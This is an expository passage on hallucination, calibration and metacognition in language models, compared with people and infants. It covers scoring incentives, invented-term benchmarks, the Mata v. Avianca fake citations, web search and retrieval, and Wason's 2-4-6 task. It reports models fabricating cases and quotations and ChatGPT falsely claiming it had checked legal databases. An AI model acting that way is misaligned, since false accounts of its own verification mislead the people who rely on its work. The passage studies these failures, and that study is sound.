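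In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this worked fairly well. Their large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, although these estimates were less reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

A calibrated model can still invent a birthday. If it has no information about the date, it should give each of the 365 possible dates a probability of about 1/365. The probabilities show this uncertainty, but the program that chooses the next token has to pick one of the dates, and the reader sees only that date. To avoid this, the model would have to give more probability to "I don't know", but it learned from texts that usually state a birthday because their writers knew it.

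Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this should happen for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many others don't appear at all.

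Post-training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes such changes partly to human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one. A model can therefore get more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting that it doesn't know.

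This doesn't always happen. In their July 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues conclude that the effect of post-training on metacognition is not yet well established. They describe a comparison in which the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 were almost equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though the instruction-trained version did slightly worse on scientific questions.

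### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models also learn to guess because of how developers score them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know". A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays will, on average, get about one right and 364 wrong, and so score higher than a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

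Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but it might still have scored "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contained a false statement.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

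$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because it will gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% confidence it would lose 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that seems to be a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above two thirds.)

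OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much the scoring matters by comparing two of the company's reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last four rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
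| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher if only right answers count. But it got three quarters of the questions wrong, almost three times as many as gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The newer model's abstentions also seem to have been selective. If it knew about as much as o4-mini and had chosen which questions to answer at random, it would have got only about 12% of all the questions right, not 22%. As with the infants' pointing, there were many fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. The models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement. gpt-5-thinking-mini still guessed too often for either penalty, since it would have scored higher by declining every question, which earns 0. But nobody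 had told it about the penalties, so it had no reason to follow those thresholds.

Kalai and colleagues are right that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. They give less evidence that public benchmarks keep developers from fixing the problem, and developers can choose a different reward for training. Kalai and two of his coauthors work at OpenAI, whose newer model was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors. The scoring argument also doesn't explain why models sound so sure. If a grader only checks whether the date is right, "possibly 3 July" could score as well as "3 July". The raters' preference for confident answers better explains the tone.

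### Terms that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested how models respond to over 60,000 invented terms and names. They recombined pieces of real ones to make new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a supposed conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Some questions asked whether the thing existed. Others assumed it did, for example by asking what it meant or when it was first introduced.

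The table shows how often some of the 21 models failed to abstain when asked about invented terms. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "When did it originate?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 11% | 51% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33% | 87% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS (20B), low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS (20B), medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% |
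| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% |

Most of these models could usually tell that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but were much more likely to go along with it when asked what it meant. Asking what a term means assumes that it exists, so the question contains a false assumption, like the one about Moses and the Ark. In one respect this is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The children's actions were more sensible than their descriptions of what they knew, while the models did better when asked directly. The comparison isn't exact, because "Does it exist?" is a question about the world and not about what the model knows.

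The figures for meaning probably exaggerate how much the models invent. One of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a person could sensibly explain what the phrase would mean. Jung and Gonen partly allow for this by counting a response as an abstention if it breaks a term into parts and presents the meaning as a guess, but they count the same explanation without hedging as a hallucination. Nobody can work out a date from the parts of a term, so giving one is much clearer evidence of invention. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never gave a date, while GPT-OSS on its low setting gave one more than half the time.

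Bigger models weren't always better. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on questions about meaning, and Qwen 3 models improved with size up to 14 billion weights but got worse at 32 billion. The reasoning models generally did worse than the others, except when asked directly whether something existed. But more reasoning helped GPT-OSS, so the extra steps don't seem to have been the problem. Jung and Gonen also mention AbstentionBench, a test with many kinds of unanswerable question, which found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining.

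A model can score well on invented terms by refusing to answer often. The models that refused most often on invented terms also tended to refuse more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen also read 64 refusals and found that 17% contained false or made-up information about related subjects.

Each of these models is more than a year old or much smaller than the leading ones. Jung and Gonen note that current chatbots often search the web first, and abstain more when they find nothing. Invented terms are still useful for testing what a model does without help, partly because models treat them much like rare real terms. Across models and question types, abstention on invented terms correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare terms, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones.

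Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions, in November 2025. It deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which is the scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend for a confidence threshold of 50%. In the first results, only three models scored above zero, and the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models may well do better.

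### Acting on uncertainty

Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring, such as judging how likely one is to be right, and control, or changing what one does as a result. The infants in Goupil and colleagues' experiment did both. Liu and colleagues find that models are uneven at monitoring and often worse at control.

They report that models are often overconfident but sometimes underconfident. In some narrow tasks, such as predicting American football results, commercial models were better than people at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, though these experiments often used fewer than 50 examples. In other experiments, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how well they had done, but models had trouble doing so. Models can also contain information that predicts whether they will succeed without changing their behaviour in response.

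Some of these results depend on how researchers ask models for their confidence. When the scale ran from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the responses used just three of the numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers. A poor confidence score can therefore come partly from the scale rather than from a lack of information inside the model.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated weighing evidence from choosing what evidence to get. They gave people and models four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time and the others showed red half the time. Players pressed buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then said which one was special. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the special one. If someone presses the first button and sees red, its chance rises to

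$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

If they see green, it falls to about 6%. The final choice should be the button with the highest chance, and in this game it is also best to keep pressing the most likely button available.

People found the special button in about 61% of games, roughly as often as the best models. Perfect play would have found it in 68%. With extended reasoning, several models weighed the evidence they had collected at least as well as people did. But every model lost more than people did by pressing the wrong buttons, and longer reasoning helped much less with this. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons with almost no regard for what it had already seen.

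Models can respond to uncertainty in text they have just read, at least when they reason at length. But they were worse than people at using what they had seen to decide what to look at next. The test was a game with stated probabilities, and handling those is easier in some ways than noticing that one has never learned a fact.

### Whether a model must always answer

A language model must always produce another token, but this doesn't force it to make things up, because it can output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be useless for most purposes.

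Haiku's refusal depended on whether a name was familiar to Haiku, which requires some information about its own memory, even if the mechanism is crude. A critic could reply that a model writes "I don't know" only because people often write it. Liu and colleagues mention a similar view, that models have no real metacognition and only reproduce complicated patterns of behaviour from their training text. This could explain where a model got the phrase, but it doesn't fully explain when the model uses it. A model that only copied its training text would write "I don't know" about whatever the writers didn't know, whether or not it had learned the answer itself.

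It is therefore too strong to say that models have no metacognitive regulation, but there is good evidence that many notice their ignorance unreliably and that a familiar name or a misleading question can make them answer anyway. People make both mistakes too. Infants also had to learn that they were allowed to ask for help, and those who hadn't showed no sign of turning to their parents more when unsure. A model rewarded only for right answers learns the less helpful lesson that admitting ignorance is never rewarded.

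## The invented court cases, and looking things up

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers replied with a brief that cited earlier decisions that supported his case, but ChatGPT had made up six of them. Judge Kevin Castel recounts how this happened in his sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*.

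The lawyer who did the research, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in New York's state courts. The case had moved to a federal court, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. He had heard about ChatGPT from relatives and the press and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year deadline for suing. He then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. ChatGPT supplied case names, courts and excerpts.

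One of the decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339. The citation refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes decisions of the federal appeals courts. Anyone who looked there would have found an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

The text of *Varghese* should have been another warning. It starts as a claim over George Varghese's death but turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish". A reader has to concentrate to notice these problems, as with the unicorn article that Constantin skimmed.

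Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found the case on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, according to the exchange reproduced by Mondaq. In early 2023, the ordinary version of ChatGPT could not search either database. It had written what people write after checking something, as had the model that wrote "Wait" without adding up its Fibonacci numbers.

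Schwartz first implied that these answers had misled him before he gave the cases to the court. He later said he had asked the question only in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted the changing story against him.

### Who could have looked

| Date in 2023 | Who could have checked | What they did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Schwartz, on a free case-law website | Quoted ChatGPT's excerpts without having the full text of any of the invented decisions |
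| 1 March | Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief | Read it for style and grammar, but read none of the cases |
| 15 March | Both, after Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases | LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it, and Schwartz assumed the cases were hard to find |
| 11 and 12 April | Both, after the court ordered copies of the decisions | LoDuca left the search to Schwartz, who collected text from ChatGPT |
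| 25 April | LoDuca, before swearing to a statement with the copies attached | Signed it without asking any questions |

Checking the *Federal Reporter* or a legal database would have stopped the error at any of these points. Avianca's lawyers searched Westlaw for two of the decisions and found neither, according to their letter to the court, which Willison quotes in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. They also looked up the docket numbers, which belonged to other cases. The court ran its own search, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it had not.

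Schwartz looked up *Varghese* at some point and couldn't find it. Castel wasn't sure whether this was before the brief or only before the April statement. Schwartz said that the case might be unpublished or difficult to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up".

In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. He faulted the lawyers for not checking ChatGPT's work and for standing by the cases after several warnings, but he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

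### Later filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Charlotin's quarterly count has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But the database can only include falsehoods that a judge noticed and wrote about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mainly by law professors, adds that most American decisions come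 from state trial courts and never appear where Charlotin could easily find them.

The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Elrod (2026) observes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that false quotations from real cases are now common, while wholly invented cases are easier to recognise. The lawyer in that appeal had filed a brief with 16 invented quotations, several of them attributed to the Supreme Court's decision in *Fox v. Vice*. That decision is real, so a reader would have had to search its text, not just check the citation, to discover that the quotations were false. The lawyer blamed publicly available summaries, but the court searched those too, couldn't find the quotations, and fined her $2,500.

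Another case from 2026 is closer to Schwartz's question to ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes a Louisiana federal court's order in *Brooks v. Lowes*. A lawyer named Wilkins had Claude draft a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in it. Wilkins told Claude about the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without review, though Claude had made up more quotations. The judge fined him $1,000 and, as The Straits Times reports in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), sent him on a three-hour course.

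The clerk's check had worked. Wilkins then asked the source of the mistake to correct it, although he needed the text of the original decisions. He now plans to have a person with a law degree check every quotation before he files a brief.

### What looking something up takes

To look something up properly, a person has to notice that they don't know it, choose a source, and judge whether it is likely to be right. They then have to compare what they find with what they believed and change their mind if necessary. Schwartz noticed that he didn't know enough about aviation law, but he chose a bad source and misjudged it. His most surprising failure was to keep believing *Varghese* was real after he found no trace of it.

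The effect of an empty search depends on what the searcher considered possible beforehand. Suppose a database contains 99% of real decisions with this kind of citation and no invented ones. The chance that a case is real, if the database doesn't have it, is

$$\frac{0.01 \times P(\text{real})}{0.01 \times P(\text{real}) + P(\text{invented})}$$

A lawyer who began 95% sure that the case was real should now put the chance at 16%. One who began 99.9% sure should still be 91% sure. A lawyer who never considers that the case might be invented gives that possibility a probability of zero, and no number of empty searches will change it. Schwartz told the court that he hadn't been looking at the case "from that point of view".

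Children learn early to judge sources. In 2005 the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris had 3- and 4-year-olds listen to two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. When the two later gave different names for an unfamiliar object, the 4-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the one who had been right. The 3-year-olds did not do this reliably, but in a second experiment both age groups preferred someone who had known objects' names to someone who had admitted not knowing them.

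Schwartz had also found two of ChatGPT's cases on his firm's research service, which may have made him trust the rest more. If a person gives two real citations, a third is likely to be real, because the person has probably read a law report. But ChatGPT could cite a well-known case correctly and invent one for an obscure point in the same conversation.

Dan Sperber and six colleagues named the wider ability "epistemic vigilance" in 2010. They argue that people could not benefit from communication for long if others could easily mislead them, so people have ways of guarding against false information. People assess the source, such as whether the speaker is competent and means well, and the content, mainly whether it fits what they already believe. They can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others. Sperber and his colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people trust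 strangers not to bump into them but still watch for anyone who isn't paying attention.

LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and trusted him, which would usually be sensible. But he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court. Schwartz trusted the decisions partly because they had captions, judges' names and detailed facts. Such details are usually decent evidence that a decision is real, because forging one takes effort and few people have a reason to do it. But a language model can produce them as easily as any other text.

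Looking things up can also make people overestimate what they know, even when the source is good. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people search online for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. The difference remained when the comparison group received the same explanations without searching for them. It appeared even when the searches had failed to produce an answer.

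Fisher and his colleagues suggest that people confuse what they can find with what they know. Their experiments measured how people rated their own knowledge, not how they behaved afterward. But someone who feels they already know a subject has less reason to open the source and read it.

### How a model searches

A language model can't open a web page by itself. It writes a search query as tokens, in a format that marks the query as a request. Other software recognises the format, stops the model, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from the longer text.

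For example, a model asked about *Varghese* might write a search query containing "925 F.3d 1339". The software would add a result showing that this page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*. The model would then predict its next tokens from text that includes evidence that *Varghese* doesn't exist, which should make "I can't find this decision" more probable.

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early system of this kind, a version of GPT-3 with a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, the current page and some information about its earlier steps, and it wrote one command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the saved quotations.

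WebGPT first learned from people who had answered questions with the same browser. OpenAI then asked people to compare pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which they would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. But OpenAI's researchers warned that the system sometimes quoted unreliable sites, and that such training could reward a model for choosing quotations that people find convincing even if they don't represent the evidence fairly.

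In 2023 companies began to connect widely used chatbots to search engines. Many products, including most legal research tools, run a search and put the results in the model's context before it starts its answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In newer systems the model usually decides whether to search, reads the results and may search again. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, can do this for many minutes before it writes a report.

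Developers can train this behaviour with rewards, as they do with reasoning. In Search-R1, a research system from 2025, researchers rewarded a model for correct final answers, which also made useful queries more probable. They left the retrieved text out of the calculation that adjusted the weights, so the model learned to use the pages it found without also learning to write them.

### Whether searching helps

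Searching helps a great deal with simple facts. In OpenAI's own tests from March 2025, GPT-4o got 38% of the questions in SimpleQA right, while a version built to search the web got 90%. These questions suit a search engine because each has one short answer that someone had confirmed online.

Harder searches need more skill. In April 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to confirm but very hard to find. People who tried the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. GPT-4o got 0.6% right without a browser and 1.9% with one, while Deep Research got about half, so access to the web was of little use to a model that hadn't learned how to search. OpenAI also found that browsing made the models more confident in wrong answers, which at least superficially resembles what Fisher and his colleagues found in people.

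Legal research tools show that retrieval reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading tools with retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with about 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Their tests date from 2024, and the tools have changed since. But in *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted that his staff had used Westlaw's AI tool, CoCounsel, to draft his brief. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the judges' account of three problematic citations in the brief.

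The largest study of AI answers about news came from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31%, the sourcing was seriously wrong, for instance because the cited page didn't support the claim or there was no source. Major factual errors appeared in 20%, and some answers still named Francis as the pope after his death. The journalists tested free versions and asked only about news, so these figures can't be applied to every search.

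In a 2025 study of medical questions, Kevin Wu and colleagues checked citations sentence by sentence and found that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Some of those statements may have been true, but readers reasonably assume that a linked page supports the sentence it follows. An unsupported citation, like the invented quotations from *Fox v. Vice*, therefore makes a claim seem better supported than it is.

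Models also misjudge when to search. Peilin Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that one system already had the information it needed for about 28% of its searches, and that systems answer without searching when they should have searched. If a model relies partly on a name's familiarity to decide when to search, as Haiku did to decide whether to answer, it will tend not to look up a well-known person's lesser-known work.

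A model that does search may find a false page. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models questions with documents in which they had altered the answer, such as the dose of a drug. The models often abandoned a correct answer for the false one, in some cases more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false figure was wildly wrong or when they had given their own first answer a high probability. This is a weak form of vigilance towards content, because a model would reject a dose a hundred times the correct one but probably accept a dose double the correct one, which could still hurt someone.

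The web also contains pages written to mislead. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard connects both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposed them to propaganda sites. NewsGuard words some of its questions to elicit the false claim, so ordinary users would probably see fewer falsehoods.

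In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort such deception can take. He put an article on his own website claiming that he was among the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism and citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. Most people would be suspicious of a flattering story whose only source was the person it flattered, but someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may not notice where the story came from.

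### Consulting a source or continuing a longer text

One reading of this is that a model with search consults sources as people do. It can write a query for the information it lacks, read the results, try another source and change its answer. As Jung and Gonen noted, it can also decline to answer when a search finds nothing. Schwartz failed to hold back in this way when he couldn't find *Varghese*.

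The other reading, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues share, is that search only gives the model more text to continue, so it makes the model more convincing without adding to what it knows. The unsupported citations are good evidence for part of their claim. A model that can attach a real link to a sentence the page doesn't support has copied what a sourced answer looks like, and readers may trust it more because of the link.

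The other part, that search doesn't make a model more knowing, is hard to reconcile with the results on simple facts. It also leaves out where the new text comes from. When ChatGPT wrote that it had double-checked *Varghese*, its next tokens depended on its own earlier output and on training that contained no such case. A search result comes from outside the model and can contradict its output, however likely that output was. People who look up a citation also just get more text, and it helps them because they didn't write it themselves.

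The second reading correctly describes how search works, but a model that works this way could still be consulting its sources. The test is whether it responds differently to good and bad ones. A model that consults sources should give up its answer when an official record contradicts it and keep it when an anonymous page does. Models seem to do this to some extent with the altered documents, mostly when the false information is implausible in itself.

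Models are at a particular disadvantage in keeping track of which sources have misled them. The 4-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiment could distrust a speaker a few minutes after hearing that speaker make mistakes. A model can do the same within one conversation, because the mistakes are in its context. But the next conversation starts with the same weights, so unless the surrounding software has stored a note, the model will rely on the hot-dog article as much as it did before. Training does give it general information about which newspapers and journals are reliable, but that helps little with a website nobody had written about when training ended.

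## Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6, and testing ideas against something outside

Looking something up works only if somebody has already found the answer. Otherwise people have to guess and test the guess. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this with a simple task in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

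The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule.

### Why 8-10-12 can't expose a wrong guess

Suppose a student guesses that the numbers go up in twos, and tests 8-10-12. Wason says that it fits. He would say so whether the rule was "numbers that go up in twos" or "any increasing numbers". Every set that goes up in twos is also increasing, so the student could test such sets forever without being told no. The set 1-2-3 doesn't go up in twos, so when Wason says that it fits too, the guess must be wrong.

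| Numbers tested | Wason's answer | "They go up in twos" | "They go up in equal steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Fits | Survives | Survives |
| 6-4-2 | Doesn't fit | Survives | Survives |
| 1-2-3 | Fits | Refuted | Survives |
| 1-4-9 | Fits | Refuted | Refuted |

A "no" doesn't always refute a guess. Both guesses in the table already imply that 6-4-2 won't fit, so that answer is consistent with both. Testing 1-2-3 doesn't rule out every wrong guess either, because its steps are equal and it would also fit a rule requiring numbers to rise in equal steps.

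One 19-year-old student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, then guessed that each number is two more than the last. Wason told her this was wrong. She tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, and guessed that the middle number is the average of the other two. After two more sets she guessed that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount, and after another, that the same number is added each time. These last three guesses were nearly the same idea in different words, and every set she had tested had equal steps. She found the rule 17 minutes in, after trying 1-4-9. Wason compares this rewording to magic, where people can blame a failed spell on its pronunciation.

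Students whose first guess at the rule was right had tested eight sets of numbers on average, while those who guessed wrong had tested fewer than four. The first group had also tested many more sets that contradicted their own stated reasons. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific.

Wason had told the students to find the rule, but their way of testing would have kept them from finding it however long they continued. Even after he rejected a rule, slightly more than half of the next sets still fitted it. One could object that the task is a trick, because the example 2-4-6 seems to hint at something more specific than increasing order. Wason accepts that the rule may have seemed too trivial to consider, but that doesn't remove the problem with how the students tested their ideas.

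### When it makes sense to look for a yes

Klayman and Ha give the best defence of Wason's students in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They say that people generally use positive tests, trying cases where they expect a yes. This isn't the same as avoiding evidence against a guess, because a positive test can come back with a no. Suppose Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers". The set 1-3-5 fits the guess that the numbers go up in twos, but he would have rejected it, refuting the guess. Negative tests, which try cases where one expects a no, could never expose the mistake in this case.

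Most of the time, people don't know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests are then usually the better choice if what people want to explain is rare. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 10 people as likely patients, 6 of them correctly. If she examines someone the rule picks out, she has a 40% chance of finding a healthy person, which would show that the rule is imperfect. If she examines one of the other 990 people, she has only about a 0.4% chance of finding one of the 4 patients the rule missed.

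More generally, let *p* be the share of cases that have the property, and suppose the guess picks out the same share. Then

$$\frac{\text{chance that a positive test refutes the guess}}{\text{chance that a negative test refutes it}} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.01, as in the town, a positive test is 99 times as likely to expose the mistake.

Increasing sets of numbers are also a minority, since only one of the six possible orders of three different numbers is increasing. The formula doesn't apply here, though, because it assumes that the guess covers about as many sets as the rule, and sets that go up in twos are a tiny fraction of all increasing sets. With *p* at about one sixth, it would otherwise favour positive tests by 5 to 1.

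Klayman and Ha's argument makes the students look less foolish and changes the advice they should get. They needed to ask whether they would have heard the same yes if their guess had been wrong, not to distrust every yes. In a later experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Ryan Tweney and colleagues helped people do this without telling them to. They called increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of saying that a set did or didn't fit. People used even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule to discover and looked for examples of both.

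### Language models and hidden rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave similar number puzzles to eleven language models, counting a model with and without a long chain of thought as two. At each turn the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and was told whether they fitted the rule. It had 45 turns, and a game counted as solved if any of its guesses was right.

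Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% of the games and GPT-4o solved 11%. Of Wason's 29 students, 21 (72%) eventually found his rule. The comparison is very rough because the rules were different and the students couldn't make 45 guesses.

The models mostly tested numbers that fitted their current guess, as people do, and the models that did this less tended to solve more games. But with a long chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the games instead of 33%, even though it proposed far fewer numbers that contradicted its guess. It may have solved more because its guesses were better.

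Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last set and propose a set with the opposite property. The other used the DAX and MED labels. For the six models with a long chain of thought, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. For the five without, the first instruction helped somewhat, but the labels lowered the average from 19% to 13%. Fine-tuning models on examples of the better behaviour also helped with another kind of discovery puzzle and with correcting wrong answers in mathematics. Developers can therefore change, to some extent, how a model tests its guesses.

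A model may already have read about 2-4-6, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. In one game the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and the rule is that all three are animals. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and tests three more vertebrates won't find out that its guess is too narrow. To find that out, it has to try something like an insect.

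GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games, the most of the twelve models, while the best model without a long chain of thought solved 41%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with between 66% and 82% for the models without a chain of thought. Across all twelve, models that relied more on positive tests solved fewer games (a correlation of −0.78). The effect of the instructions in the number puzzles makes it more likely that the choice of tests caused the difference in success, though the correlation alone can't establish this.

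Each model also acted as the judge in its own games, which is an unusual weakness in the experiment. A person checked a sample of the judgements, and most of the models were right 85% to 95% of the time. In the sample, games with a mistaken judgement succeeded about as often as the others, so bad judging probably doesn't explain the failures.

In 92% of the games it failed, GPT-5.2-Chat also guessed at some point a rule about the words themselves, such as that they all begin with the same letter. This is a little like Stoljar and Zhang's claim that ChatGPT could reason only about words and not about the world. But the stronger models made such guesses more often in the games they lost than in the games they won, and to win they had to find out what the things the words referred to had in common.

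### Infants who bang and drop

Most of Wason's students had little reason to doubt their first guess. Among those whose first announced rule was wrong, only about 4% of the sets they had tested by then had got the answer "no", and nothing had surprised them. Infants seem to investigate things specifically when something surprises them.

In 2015 the psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-old infants events that looked impossible. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*, a later study of a similar idea in dogs, describes the experiment. An object seemed to pass through a solid wall, float without support, or disappear behind one screen and come out from behind another. The infants could then play with that object or a new one. They explored the object from the impossible event more than infants who had seen a matching ordinary event, and were more likely to learn something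 new about it.

What the infants did with the object also depended on what they had seen. Those who had watched it pass through a wall tended to bang it, which tests whether it is solid, and those who had watched it float tended to drop it, which tests whether it falls. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the infants as exploring "as though they are trying to explain the outcome".

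A simpler explanation is that surprise makes infants more active. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* points out that unexpected changes make rats' movements more random. An infant who bangs, fingers and mouths a surprising object will discover that some of these actions are informative, and may repeat them without having planned a test. Such behaviour could well begin this way. But this explanation less easily accounts for why infants who had seen different events did different things with the object, unless they had already learned by 11 months what banging and dropping reveal.

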